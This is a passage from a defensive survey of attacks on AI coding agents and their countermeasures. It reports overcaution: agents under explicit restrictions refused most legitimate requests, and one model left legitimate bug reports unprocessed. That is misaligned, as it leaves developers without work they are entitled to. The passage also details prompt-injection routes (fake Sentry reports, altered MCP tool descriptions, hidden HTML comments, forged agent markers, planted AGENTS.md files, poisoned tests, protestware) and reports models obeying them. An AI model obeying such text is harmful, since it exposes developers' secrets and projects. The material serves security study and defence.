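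|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 94.7% | 100% | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Explicit restrictions | 6.0% | 60.7% | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The warning made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It appeared to help GPT-5.4-mini more, but most of that improvement came from two of the ten attacks. In one of them, the model stopped installing the legitimate package as well as the untrusted one in every trial, so it was avoiding all package installations rather than judging them better.

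The explicit restrictions prevented most of the attacks, but under them GPT-5.4-mini completed only about a fifth of the legitimate requests. It still deleted the agent's history in 53.3% of the attacks, yet it never deleted outdated cache files when the request was legitimate. In every trial, both models also refused to add a harmless test entry through the application's own interface, the legitimate counterpart to stealing an access key.

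Some of these refusals were arguably correct. One legitimate request was to add a key to the list of accepted logins so that an automated deployment system could connect. The agent received the request in a test failure, which doesn't give it permission to change who may log in to the developer's computer. A careful agent would stop and ask, but nobody was there to answer, and the researchers counted only completed requests. The figures therefore somewhat overstate the harm from refusals, though not for ordinary tasks like the cache files.

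The restriction on repeated tests worked much better. It stopped that attack in every trial, and both models still completed the legitimate version of the task, rebuilding a cache once. Endless repetition is rarely useful, so a rule against it rarely blocks legitimate work. Installing packages and using credentials are part of normal development, and a rule against them blocks them even when the agent has a good reason.

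Even the 6.0% is probably a best case, because the researchers wrote the restrictions knowing which attacks they would test, and an operator wouldn't know the attacks in advance. They suggest that a stronger defence would record which component produced a message and limit the actions that message can influence, but they didn't build one.

### False entries in an error-monitoring service

Runtime feedback can also come from people who have no control over the software. In June 2026, Tenet Security reported an attack through Sentry, a service that collects errors from running applications. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that an outsider can send Sentry a false error report without breaking into anything. Sentry accepts reports from applications that run in visitors' browsers, so the credential for sending them is public by design.

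A false report can contain a command that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asks an agent to deal with the open errors, the agent retrieves the false report along with the genuine ones. According to Muncaster, the attack worked in 85% of Tenet's tests with widely used agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry credentials could be used to submit such reports. Not all of them were necessarily vulnerable, because the attack also requires a coding agent that reads the reports and can run commands.

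A Sentry error report combines Sentry's labels and layout with content from whoever submitted the error. The agents assumed that all of the text was Sentry's own because it came from a trusted service. The report is reliable evidence that Sentry received an error with that text, but not that the text is trustworthy. The developer chose Sentry and trusts it, but that doesn't give a stranger's report any authority.

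Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix its cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one text. Sentry has a point, since it would lose much of its purpose if it stopped accepting reports from browsers. But the filter doesn't block false reports with different text.

The Next Web also reports that agents ran the command even when they had instructions to ignore untrusted data. The general warning in the CARI experiments similarly had only a weak effect. Tenet concludes that such an attack can now be stopped only at the moment when the agent decides to act. That conclusion suits Tenet's business, which is securing AI agents, but both sets of tests suggest that telling a model to be careful isn't enough.

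An agent can still use such a report by looking up the function that supposedly failed, trying to reproduce the error and repairing the code. If it can't find or reproduce the fault, it should tell the developer rather than run the suggested command to see whether it helps.

### Tools from other publishers

Agents usually reach services like Sentry through a tool server, a program that gives the agent extra tools. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. The model reads the server's descriptions of its tools before using them, then reads the results they return.

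Results from a read-only tool can still be unsafe. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* describes a server that lets agents read Sentry data but not change it. This protects the data in Sentry, but the server passes on some fields word for word, including values that an application's users supplied. An outsider's text can therefore still reach an agent that has permission to run commands on the developer's computer.

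Tool descriptions need a separate check because they can influence the agent even if it never calls the tool. Under OpenAI's ranking, they can also take priority over the user's messages. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. A tool server offered a harmless tool, then changed the tool's description. The new description altered how the agent used a separate WhatsApp tool, which the user had approved for legitimate use, and the attacker received the user's message history.

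An approval therefore covers only the description the user saw. Codex already requires another review when a project changes one of its hooks, and the same rule would make sense for tool descriptions. It wouldn't help with results, which are different each time. Fu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a malicious server used a tool's description to steer the agent's choice of tool, then added instructions in the result.

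Tenet advises organisations to find out which tools their agents connect to, whether those tools return untrusted data, and what prevents that data from triggering commands. An operator can often answer the second question by checking who can write to the service. Data from a private database with a few trusted users may be trustworthy, but if a service collects errors from a public website, the operator has to assume that any visitor can put text in front of the agent.

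## Reading issues, pull requests and comments written by outsiders

In most public repositories on GitHub, anyone with an account can open an issue, comment on one, or propose a change in a pull request. Many projects now run agents that read this text as soon as it arrives. A triage agent labels new issues and looks for duplicates, a review agent comments on pull requests, and a build agent runs commands on the server where the project builds and tests its code. GitHub starts these agents through workflows, which are automated steps that run when something happens in the repository.

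A workflow often gives its agent the project's credentials, such as a token that can change the repository. A stranger can try to misuse those credentials by writing to the agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that a researcher demonstrated this in April 2026 with agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

Outsiders write issues and the maintainers' agents read them, so the likely victim of a malicious issue is the project itself. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the roles are reversed for a README, which maintainers write and visitors' agents read. A malicious README therefore harms the project's users, and usually only a maintainer could have put it there.

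### How many workflows outsiders can influence

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 workflows that use AI. In 881 of them, their program found a path that carried text from issues, pull requests or comments into the model, and from there to something that could change the project. A check kept outsiders from starting 362 of these workflows. The researchers reviewed the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, about 4% of all the workflows. The text came from an issue's title or body in 86.5% of these cases.

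Most of the effective checks were built into actions, the reusable components from which people assemble workflows. Projects had added a working check of their own in only 56 of the 881 workflows. But only 21 of the 1,033 actions the researchers analysed offered any control over who could start them, so most projects that relied on the action for that control had no protection.

### Hidden text

GitHub issues and pull requests can contain HTML comments. The web page doesn't display them, but they remain in the raw text that most agents receive, so an agent can read instructions that a maintainer viewing the page doesn't see. In July 2026, for example, someone opened an issue in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. It looked to a maintainer like an ordinary bug report about access keys, but the raw text also contained instructions meant to make the project's duplicate-finding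 agent expose the workflow's token.

Most hidden comments are harmless. Many projects have a template for new issues, with hidden notes on how to fill it in, and GitHub copies the whole template into each new issue. An agent that treats every hidden comment as an attack will ignore a lot of legitimate text.

In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published the first large count of hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub. They collected all 95.1 million public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. They took another 47.6 million items, including comments, from an archive that reaches back to August 2025. The table shows how they narrowed down these items.

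| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text, apart from known bots' markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast model told to flag anything doubtful | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Not copied entirely from the project's templates | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the second model had kept. Without it, the researchers would have blamed contributors for the projects' own template text. The human reviewers then removed false positives, people's tests of their own agents, and markers that no AI seemed to read.

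The researchers also scanned the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories and found hidden text for agents in 107 of them. They sorted all the findings into four categories by use.

| Use | Issues, pull requests and comments | Repositories with such text in the README | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating or instructing a project's own agents | 1,519 | 0 | An agent claims an issue so that other agents skip it |
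| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 80 | A request that GitHub's Copilot write its review in Japanese |
| Restricting agents | 345 | 23 | A request to leave a section for the human contributor to fill in |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 4 | An attempt to obtain a workflow's token |

Whether a text is an attack depends on whom it harms. A project may tell its own triage agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking the project.

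These counts are minimums. The archive is far from complete, and in August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers' own collection. Human reviewers could correct the models' false alarms but couldn't recover anything the models had missed. The study also excluded instructions written in plain sight, so it doesn't measure how common those are.

### The attacks

The 43 attacks in issues and pull requests amount to one for every 3.3 million items, but they were unevenly spread. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. More than half of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually for triage. Nine mentioned tools or output fields that appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attackers had read those files.

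Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets, and eight tried to falsify the agent's verdict, for example by getting a triage agent to mark an issue as approved. The other 16 tried to use the agent for unrelated jobs, but 11 of these came from one account and tried to get agents to promote that account's repositories. At least six of the 43 sent data to services that security researchers often use for testing. So there were probably well under 43 independent, malicious attackers.

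The four README attacks used only two texts, each of which appeared in two copies of a repository. One text told visitors' agents to buy a digital token, and the other to run a long setup without asking the user. Nakibly and Babo found no attacks in another 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories.

On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so a project that starts using an agent to search old issues may expose the agent to attacks posted months earlier.

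### Markers that anyone can copy

Two thirds of the findings were hidden text that projects used to direct their own agents. This category grew from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026. Most of it was notes between agents, and the rest was instructions from maintainers, templates or workflows. In one project, before working on an issue, an agent posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds, rereads the thread, and goes ahead only if its claim is the earliest.

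Hidden markers are convenient because every agent can already read the thread. But anyone who can comment can post the same marker, and its format is visible in the raw text. If the receiving agent or script checks only the format, an outsider can claim work or change its status. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check, and a forger would gain most from these.

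They found no attack that copied a project's real marker, and they didn't examine whether the receiving programs check the author, though some may well do so. They advise accepting markers only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts, and recording permissions in something only maintainers can set, such as a label.

### Testing the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by giving all 43 to five models in a simulation. Each model had a short system prompt for the relevant job and four simulated tools, and the researchers recorded its first response. They then repeated the test with the hidden HTML comments removed. They counted an action as obeying the comments only if the same model hadn't taken it without them.

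GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%). It followed none of the 11 promotional issues and a quarter of the other attacks, including half of the attempts to falsify a verdict and about a fifth of the attempts to steal secrets. The other four models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra) followed none of the attacks.

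The small model's result matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a cheap model. The zeros are imprecise, because a model that obeyed 5% of such attacks would still have an 11% chance of obeying none of 43, and a real agent would take many more steps. Resistance also had a drawback. Opus returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and it still returned none for six after the researchers removed the hidden text, so some legitimate bug reports would have gone unprocessed.

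No model carried out an attack once the HTML comments were removed, which was almost inevitable because the study included only attacks in hidden text.

### Why most alarms are false

Rare attacks are hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose a detector scans 142.7 million items, catches all 43 attacks among them, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless items. It raises about 142,700 false alarms, or 3,300 for each attack. Checking only items with hidden text reduces the false alarms to about 4,900, or 114 per attack. For half of the alarms to be real when checking all the items, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 3.3 million harmless items.

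The models in the study had a false-alarm rate far below 0.1%, but most of their alarms were still wrong. Of the items left after the template check, they had labelled 1,019 as attacks, and reviewers confirmed 32. The other 987 were only 0.0007% of everything scanned. The models had mistaken the remaining 11 attacks for attempts to steer an agent's writing.

Searching for keywords did little better. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 116 of the remaining 123 candidates were false positives. These included 53 cases where ordinary English happened to match, 29 vulnerability reports or security discussions, and 12 tests of filters.

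Tools that look for vulnerable workflows have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues compared their program with four others, which each raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts. They checked a sample of 400 alerts that the other tools had raised but their own had not, and found 13 real vulnerabilities.

The balance between real attacks and false alarms is different for a single project. The Gemini CLI repository had four of the attacks, the first in March and the last in August 2026, and its issue numbers rose by about 7,300 in between. A detector with a 0.1% error rate would have raised about seven false alarms in that time, few enough for a maintainer to check easily. This example favours the detector, because the project is the most heavily attacked in the study and the period starts and ends with an attack. For a project that nobody attacks, every alarm is false. A detector is most useful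 where attacks are likely and a person can look at each alarm.

### Showing the agent what people see

GitHub removes HTML comments before it passes an issue or comment to Copilot cloud agent, its background coding agent, so the agent and the maintainer read much the same text. Removing the comments would probably stop most hidden instructions. Nakibly and Babo searched READMEs for text hidden in several ways, and 105 of the 107 repositories where they found any used HTML comments.

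Removing every comment also removes the project's own markers, reviewer settings and requests to agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only what outsiders wrote. This is hard because GitHub copies the project's template text into posts by contributors. A filter that checks only who posted an item would delete the project's own notices, so it also has to compare the text with the template.

Removing hidden comments doesn't fully protect an agent, because visible text can mislead it too. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as reviewers of a pull request that contained a security flaw. Three of them (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) overlooked the flaw because of a misleading statement in the pull request's description.

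### Restricting who can reach the agent

Only people with write access to a repository can start Copilot cloud agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes a similar default for who can start GitHub Agentic Workflows, and advises caution about letting everyone start them in a public repository.

Limiting who can start an agent isn't enough if a maintainer asks it to work on a stranger's issue, so GitHub Agentic Workflows can also filter what the agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter checks the author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has endorsed the text, rather than the content, because attackers can always reword an instruction to avoid a content filter. In public repositories, the filter by default lets through posts by owners, members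 and collaborators, along with merged changes and a few other trusted sources.

This default would make a public triage agent nearly useless, since most of the issues it should sort come from other people. For triage, GitHub recommends a lower setting that admits contributors but excludes accounts with no history in the project. That setting would have blocked at least 29 of the 30 attacks that outsiders posted in Nakibly and Babo's study. It would also block bug reports from users who have never contributed to the software.

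Maintainers can let an individual issue through by adding a label. They approve the displayed version, so the project should still remove hidden comments before the agent reads the issue. The filter also doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account.

### Separating reading from credentials

An agent that reads strangers' text doesn't need to hold the credentials for acting on it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how GitHub Agentic Workflows keep the agent away from those credentials. The agent runs in an isolated container without secrets and can only read from GitHub. It submits proposed comments, issues or pull requests to a buffer. After the agent has finished, other programs check that each change is of a permitted kind, limit the number of changes and remove any secrets. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further check for signs of prompt injection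 and malicious code. The workflow makes the changes only after these checks.

GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between security and usefulness, because coding agents need compilers, scripts and project files. It gives the agent read-only access to much of the server but hides selected folders. Changes happen after the agent has finished, so it also can't react to their results.

This kind of separation is easy to get wrong. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub action kept secrets from shell commands but not from the tool that reads files. An agent can also leak information even if no credential is stolen. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes a July 2026 demonstration in which a public issue steered an agent that could read private repositories and post publicly.

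The model's answer may also reach a program that does have credentials. This happened in 419 of the 496 exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues found. Typically, a model with no tools suggested something, and a script acted on it with the project's permissions. The script should accept only expected values, such as labels from a fixed list. An attacker may still get the wrong label applied, but that usually does little damage.

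### Settings tested on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues ran their attacks on real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. This matters when assessing an agent because simulations were often wrong. Of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, the best of three simulated benchmarks predicted four, and the other two predicted none.

The most successful attack method in the tests used an instruction file. To review a pull request, a workflow usually downloads the proposed version of the project. If the contributor has added a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, the harness loads it as the project's own instructions, although nobody has accepted it. Seven of the nine models followed both malicious files they received, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted. By contrast, six of the nine resisted every attempt to plant instructions in the text of an issue or pull request.

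The researchers then tested several defences against nine attacks delivered through pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much each defence hindered normal reviewing.

| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't store GitHub's token with the downloaded code | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, including the shell | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
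| Remove Markdown files from the download | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| The three settings above together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| All four settings together | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

The first defence is a one-line change that had no downside in these tests, so every project that doesn't need the stored token should make it. Removing Markdown files blocks the planted instruction file, but it also hides legitimate documentation changes from the reviewer and misses configuration in other formats. For example, Gemini CLI loads custom commands from TOML files, but the researchers didn't test these as a route for attacks.

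Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. The score of four out of five understates the drawback for an open-source project, which would lose automated review for every newcomer. The last row looks worse than it is because the researchers counted a misled review as a successful attack even if the agent couldn't merge anything.

Each result comes from five runs per attack. An attack that failed all five times could still work up to 43% of the time, so the zeros don't prove safety.

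Two attacks still worked against the first three defences combined. One used a very long description to run up the project's bill, at about $1.11 per pull request. The other was the misleading description that made a reviewer overlook a flaw. Taking away tools or credentials can't prevent the second attack, because the agent only fails to report a problem. A maintainer who accepts outside contributions therefore still has to read security-relevant code, even if the agent reported no problems.

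## Reviewing changes to documentation, dependency, build and test files

Once a maintainer merges a stranger's pull request, agents find its text in the project's own files, where a filter that screens issues by author no longer applies. Other people receive the change when they next pull the project's latest version. Few of them read what changed, so the review before the merge may be the only time anyone examines the edit.

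### How an edit becomes an action

A new line in a README or an AGENTS.md file has an effect only if the model reads it and acts on it. Results for such files vary widely. Kao and colleagues' altered READMEs often succeeded, but Santos de Moura and colleagues' malicious instruction files had no clear effect on code security.

An attacker can do harm through dependency files, install scripts, build scripts and tests without persuading the model of anything. Suppose a contributor changes one version number in a manifest. A maintainer merges the change, and a developer pulls it and asks an agent to run the tests. The agent notices that a package is out of date and runs the usual installation command. The package manager downloads the new version and may also run a script that the package's publisher included, with the same access to the computer as the agent's own commands. The model never sees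 that script, so training it to resist planted instructions doesn't help. It only decides to install the project's packages, which is reasonable.

A test's code runs regardless of the model's judgment of it, and its output returns to the model, which may act on it. A reviewer therefore has to check both what a changed test does and what it prints.

### How often agents ran poisoned build and test files

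In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this risk with a benchmark called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). They took 20 popular repositories, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java, and added code that would send a secret from the computer to an outside server. In half of the runs, the changed file contained the harmful code, and in the other half it called a separate script.

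The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4. It covered every combination of four tasks, four ways of phrasing the request, three sets of additional instructions, all 20 repositories and both versions of the attack, for a total of 1,920 runs. An attack succeeded only if the secret reached a test server. A second model, GPT-4o, decided whether the agent had flagged the harmful content or refused it. Its overall alert rate matched that of human reviewers on a sample of 192 runs.

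| Task | Poisoned file | Attacks that succeeded | Runs with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | Build configuration | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |

With about 480 runs per task, these differences in success are too large to be chance. The paper's headline gives the largest gap as 4.5-fold, but 45.5% is 5.3 times 8.6%. In the runs without additional instructions, the gap was about tenfold (44.7% against 4.4%).

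The agent raised an alert in only 1.3% of the bug-fix runs, so the low rate for bug fixes doesn't mean that it recognised the danger. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent fixing a bug works more selectively and is less likely to run the poisoned file. If so, the harmful code remains in the project until someone asks for the full test suite.

The difference between testing and setup probably also reflects how the agent treats the files it reads. Without additional instructions, the agent read the poisoned file in 72.3% of test runs and 86.4% of setup runs. When it read the file, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time during testing and 26.4% during setup. In one repository, the agent inspected the manifest during setup, noticed a suspicious install script and warned the user before running it. When asked to run the same project's tests, it read the poisoned test file and kept fixing and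 rerunning the tests without comment. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents inspect configuration files but treat test files as infrastructure to run. This is plausible, but the two tasks used different poisoned files, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the file.

Running the tests was also the riskiest task for the other agents. Without additional instructions, attacks on that task succeeded in 41.9% of runs on Codex with GPT-5.5, 13.1% on OpenCode with GPT-5.4, and 12.2% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap between Codex and OpenCode suggests that the harness matters a great deal, though part of it may reflect how much work each agent did, because OpenCode also completed fewer tasks. The Claude Code results include no completed tasks in 610 scored runs, which suggests a fault in the runs or the scoring, so its low attack success rate may not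 indicate good judgement.

In all these experiments, the agent could do anything without asking for approval, and every attack tried to steal data. The figures show what happened once a poisoned file was in place, but not how often developers encounter one.

### Why security rules raised alerts but stopped few attacks

One set of additional instructions contained ordinary programming advice ("skills"). Another combined those skills with security rules, such as not running unverified code and asking for confirmation before making network requests. Comparing the two shows the effect of the security rules. The rates below combine the published results for the four ways of phrasing the request.

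| Task | Attacks that succeeded, skills only | Attacks that succeeded, with rules | Alerts, skills only | Alerts, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 48.8% | 43.1% | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| Set up the project | 26.3% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| Add a feature | 16.9% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Fix a bug | 9.6% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| All tasks | 25.5% | 22.3% | 10.1% | 14.8% |

The rise in alerts is probably real, but the fall in successful attacks could easily be due to chance. With no additional instructions, 22.6% of attacks succeeded, almost the same as with the rules. The rules may have helped during setup, but even there the evidence is weak.

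Zhu and colleagues explain that the alert often comes too late. An agent may start the tests, look into an odd result and then warn the user about code that has already sent the secret. They recommend that the harness block further actions as soon as the agent raises an alert, but this works only if the alert comes before the harmful command.

The rules also added alerts in only about 5% of runs, so even perfectly timed warnings could have prevented few additional attacks. The rule about confirmation was of limited use because nobody was there to confirm anything. It might work better when a developer is present.

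### Why a vague request is not a defence

Zhu and colleagues based their prompt styles on 635 real requests to coding agents that people posted on social media. Attacks succeeded less often with very short, incomplete requests (20.5%) than with the standard wording (25.8%). The evidence for this difference is weak, because it was the only one of three comparisons to reach statistical significance (p = 0.036).

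The paper explains the effect of a vague request in two opposite ways. In the main results, it says the request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and so discover the poisoned file. In a later case study, it says the agent does less. There, the standard request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands, including one that reached the harmful code. The short request led to 37 tool calls and two test commands, neither of which reached it.

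The second explanation fits the results better. Agents given short requests read the poisoned file about as often as the others and raised slightly fewer alerts. They also completed 54.7% of tasks, down from 62.3%, although the paper gives conflicting figures for task success elsewhere.

Even so, the case study is a poor illustration because it comes from a request to change code. For bug fixes and features together, short requests had a slightly higher attack success rate than standard ones (13.4% against 11.7%). The overall reduction came entirely from setup and testing tasks. Whatever caused it, an operator gains little from vague requests, since 40.5% of runs with short requests completed the task without leaking the secret, compared with 42.5% of runs with standard ones.

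### A stolen maintainer account

An attacker can also reach a project through the packages it installs, without changing any of the project's own files. On 31 March 2026, this happened to users of axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to send web requests. Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise* reports that axios has over 100 million downloads a week and that 174,000 other packages depend on it.

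*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's account of how the attack began. The attacker posed as a company founder, invited the lead maintainer to a video meeting and persuaded them to install software that gave the attacker control of their computer. With the maintainer's credentials, the attacker published two malicious versions of axios on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Both versions installed another package that downloaded and ran a remote-control program during installation.

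The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC, and outsiders began to detect the attack at about 01:00. The attacker used the stolen account to delete users' reports. Another contributor to axios contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15.

An agent that installed the latest axios in those three hours would have run the attacker's code, even if it was good at recognising suspicious instructions. According to United Nations University's *when trust becomes a weapon*, neither running npm's audit command afterwards nor inspecting the installed package would reveal the compromise. Anyone who installed an affected version should assume that the attacker has their passwords and keys, and replace them.

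A review of changes to the axios repository would have missed the supply chain attack because the attacker published two malicious versions directly to npm. In *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, Willison (2026) noted as a useful warning sign that neither version had a matching release on GitHub.

### A trusted maintainer with hostile instructions

In the axios case, someone else was using the maintainer's account, but the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, personally added an instruction meant to make coding agents do damage.

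Nesbitt's *protestware for coding agents* (2026) describes jqwik 1.10.0, released on 25 May 2026. Whenever this version ran a project's tests, it printed an instruction for agents to delete the project's jqwik tests and code. People at an ordinary terminal didn't see this text, but it remained in the captured output that an agent reads. A user found the instruction two days later while checking an automated update.

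The maintainer considers generative AI unethical and called the message "openly communicated resistance". The release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents, and the source code made the message's purpose clear. But few developers read a test tool's release notes before accepting a minor update.

Most package checks are designed to catch impostors or harmful code, and this release involved neither. The real maintainer published it in the normal way. Nesbitt points out that security scanners look for install scripts, network connections and file changes, whereas this version only printed one extra sentence. That sentence could do harm only if an agent obeyed it.

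The maintainer's identity is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent should follow the text. Maintainers have a say in how people contribute to their projects, as with NetworkManager's rare-word rule, but a package's author has no similar say over the code of everyone who uses the package. The message is also tool output, which has no authority by default, whoever wrote it.

A later version, 1.10.1, kept the message but made it visible to people and less destructive. Crosley explains in *when the maintainer is the attacker* that the usual remedies don't apply, because the registry has no impostor's release to withdraw and the file's digital fingerprint is correct for the official file. Crosley concludes that the only remaining protection is an agent that resists the instruction. This overlooks that users can simply keep the earlier version or stop using the package, as the user who reported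 the problem did.

### Choosing which changes to review

No single check would have caught both the axios attack and the jqwik message. The table compares six measures that a project can combine.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | What it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reviewer for sensitive files | Changes by outsiders and agents that nobody has examined | Harm the reviewer doesn't notice; packages that change outside the repository | Every change to those files |
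| Exact package versions | New releases that nobody has accepted | A harmful version that someone has already accepted | Improvements and security fixes |
| Lockfile check | Unexpected packages, versions and download addresses | Harmful code in an expected package | Very little, if automated |
| Install scripts turned off | Package code that runs during installation | Code that runs when a program or test uses the package | Packages that need a script |
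| Waiting period for new releases | Harmful releases that the registry removes quickly | Releases that nobody reports or removes | All updates, including urgent fixes |
| Review of the agent's edits to instruction files | Bad rules that would affect later sessions | Harmful rules that look ordinary | Useful corrections |

On GitHub, maintainers can start by assigning owners to particular files and blocking any merge that changes those files until an owner approves it. They should assign owners to instruction files, dependency files, build and test scripts, the workflows that start agents, and the file that names the owners. They should also include the support code that test suites load before the tests start, since reviewers may pay it less attention than the tests. In a README, owners should review any change to commands, addresses or setup steps, but they don't need to approve every spelling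 correction.

Someone who only uses the project can't decide who reviews its changes, but before starting an agent on a newly pulled version, they can use Git to list what has changed in the same files since the last version they checked. If that is a lot to read, as it may be for a busy project, running the agent in a disposable environment is more practical.

### Controlling what an installation runs

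A manifest often accepts a range of versions, so without a lockfile the same installation command can fetch different code tomorrow. A lockfile records the exact versions and usually a fingerprint of each package file. A project would have been safe during the attack if its lockfile named an older version of axios and its installation command followed the lockfile strictly.

npm's ordinary installation command changes the lockfile if it disagrees with the manifest, whereas its clean-install command stops with an error. An agent should use the clean-install command unless the user has asked it to add or update a package. Otherwise, a routine request to run the tests may also change the project's packages.

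A lockfile can be thousands of lines long, so people rarely read it closely. A program can check that the lockfile matches the manifest, that every package comes from an approved registry and that no new packages have appeared without explanation. A person then needs to look only at the exceptions. In the axios case, an unfamiliar new dependency in a minor update would have been a good reason to stop.

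Install scripts are a separate problem because they run before anyone has used the package. In June 2026, GitHub, which operates npm, called them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" (The Hacker News, *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default*, 2026). An installation could run scripts from the packages a project had chosen and from all the packages those depended on.

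GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) describes the change that followed in July. From version 12, npm doesn't run scripts from dependencies unless the project has approved them. It also blocks packages from Git repositories and other web addresses by default. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* describes similar settings that a project can turn on for packages from local files and folders.

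Developers list the approved scripts in the project's manifest, package.json, so a reviewer has to treat an addition to that list as permission to run code. An agent shouldn't approve a script just because an installation failed. The new default covers only scripts from dependencies, so it doesn't cover the suspicious script that Codex noticed in the CIPR example, which was in the project's own manifest.

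Older versions of npm don't have the new default. On 11 July 2026, an attacker published a version of the package jscrambler that stole credentials as soon as someone installed it. According to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026), this version also took the configuration files of AI coding tools.

Turning off install scripts doesn't help if the harmful code runs later. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with millions of recorded downloads whose harmful code ran only when a program used the package. An agent might install such a package safely and then trigger the harmful code by running the tests. The jqwik message also appeared only when tests ran.

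Some developers check a package's signed build record, which identifies the automated workflow that built the package. The record can expose a release uploaded with stolen credentials, but it can't show that the code is safe. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid records. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another such package a month later.

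### Waiting before accepting an update

Several package managers can ignore releases younger than a chosen number of days. A one-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions of axios, which were available for about three hours. Waiting works because other people, including security companies, examine new releases in the meantime.

Waiting a week to update jqwik would have given developers time to learn about the message, but the version stayed available, so an update tool that checked only a release's age would have accepted it on the eighth day. Someone still has to check for reports of problems before accepting the update.

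Delaying dependency updates also delays security fixes. If attackers are already exploiting a fault in the installed version, waiting a week may be riskier than updating at once. The operator can allow exceptions for such fixes, but a person should approve each one after checking that the fault and the new version are genuine. An agent shouldn't make an exception just because it reads in an error message that an update is urgent.

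### Reviewing the agent's own edits

Sharma found that agents increasingly maintain the files that contain their instructions. Many of their edits are useful, such as correcting a test command so the next agent doesn't repeat a mistake.

An edit can give text more authority than it had. If the agent records a suggestion from an error message in AGENTS.md as a rule, the harness may load it in the next session with the same label as the user's request. The new agent sees a project rule with nothing to show where it came from. Fu and colleagues saw a planted instruction spread in a similar way through a test file.

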